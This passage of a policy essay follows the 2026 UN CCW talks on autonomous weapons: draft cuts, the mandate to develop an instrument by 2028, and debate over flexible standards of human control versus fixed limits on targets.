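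Other records support much of this account. The ICRC paper confirms that the July draft contained all four technical terms. According to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair circulated a revision on 3 September, with a day and a half left, that kept some disputed terms and added explanations of them. If those were the same four terms, states removed them in the last hours. After the adoption, Austria told the other parties that a few delegations had made fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs were gone.

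The chair made some of the cuts to try to reach a compromise. He removed one paragraph on 3 September because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things, so its removal may explain part of what Human Rights Watch noticed.

In a smaller change that matters more to commanders, the same revision required only that a weapon can be understood, because the chair thought it difficult to ensure that people understand it. A weapon could meet this requirement if a test report explained it, even if no commander had read the report. The American directive has much the same weakness, because its test is whether a weapon allows human judgement, not whether anyone exercises it.

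Human Rights Watch's list omits one important cut, probably because it happened earlier. A December 2025 draft restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This limit was gone by July. The ICRC wants it back because other objects can change status during a mission. For example, a bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target at launch but an ordinary civilian bus an hour later, when the weapon finds it.

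The use of the four munitions would comply with this limit, because the commander approved only military radars as targets. But the limit would not have saved the technicians at the airfield, because the munition mistook their weather radar for a military one. Even with a limit on targets, commanders need to know what the weapon might mistake for an allowed target.

### The mandate to 2028

The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of which were parties to the convention, making up a majority of its members. Before the conference, it joined Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots in asking for a mandate to negotiate a treaty within one year (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

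The CCW works by consensus, so a majority of states cannot adopt binding rules on its own. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were set to oppose binding rules, and that the United States had proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

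The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group must now deliver a product by a deadline, which earlier mandates for discussion did not require, but any party that objects to a binding treaty in 2026 can still do so in 2028.

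States that lose patience could negotiate a treaty in another forum, as they did with landmines, which led to the Ottawa Convention. The United States never ratified that treaty, though WGCU notes that it gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. If the main military powers didn't join a treaty on autonomous weapons, it might still influence them in the same way, but their commanders would have no duty to follow it.

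### Flexible standards and fixed limits

The argument for words such as "appropriate" is that weapons vary. A rule that someone must always be able to stop the weapon would forbid a CAPTOR mine in deep water, because the mine has no communications link. A flexible standard could allow it if strict limits made up for the lack of a link.

The case against Russia's position is that a state can describe almost any arrangement as appropriate. Suppose a force releases munitions over a whole province for ten hours, with no communications link, and tells the commander only that the munitions passed their tests. Outsiders would have no agreed standard on which to base an objection. Austria warned of this at the September meeting when it asked states to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

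The American directive shows that a flexible phrase can constrain officials somewhat if they must answer specific questions about it. To approve the munitions for the province, they would have to verify that the design kept each engagement within the time and area the commander intended and accounted for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They could still approve too much, and the public might never learn why, but they would have to make a decision that someone could later examine.

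States could build on this without agreeing on one level of control for every weapon. An instrument could require them to state, for each weapon, what the commander must know, what limits apply, what feedback the commander receives, who can stop an attack and what records are kept. It could allow a weapon to have no feedback or no means of intervention, as with the mine, but the state would have to explain what replaced it. If the four munitions had no link, for example, they would need a much smaller area or a much shorter time limit.

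A commander could give good answers and still approve whatever the software proposes. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked AFP what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement rather than rubber-stamp a recommendation. In the same Gulf News article, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy said that American forces engaged up to 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026. That is one every 86 seconds around the clock, so ten teams sharing the work equally would have about 14 minutes for each target if they did nothing else. Rickli considers the Geneva talks too narrow because they leave out software that makes such recommendations.

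The ICRC wants some limits to apply to everyone. Besides the restriction to targets that are military objects by nature, it proposes banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that use people as a target profile. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article on its law blog, renewed the call for such a ban after the conference.

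Nobody has shown that a machine can reliably recognise surrender. Opponents of a permanent ban can reply that a future machine might do this better than a frightened soldier. If so, a permanent ban would lead to more deaths, but states could amend a treaty if someone showed that a machine was reliable.

A ban on certain targets is also easier to verify than a standard of control. An inspector with access to the munitions' signal library could see at once whether it contained only radars, but inspecting the weapon would not show how carefully a commander had thought about using it. The inspector's finding would be valid only until someone loaded a new library.
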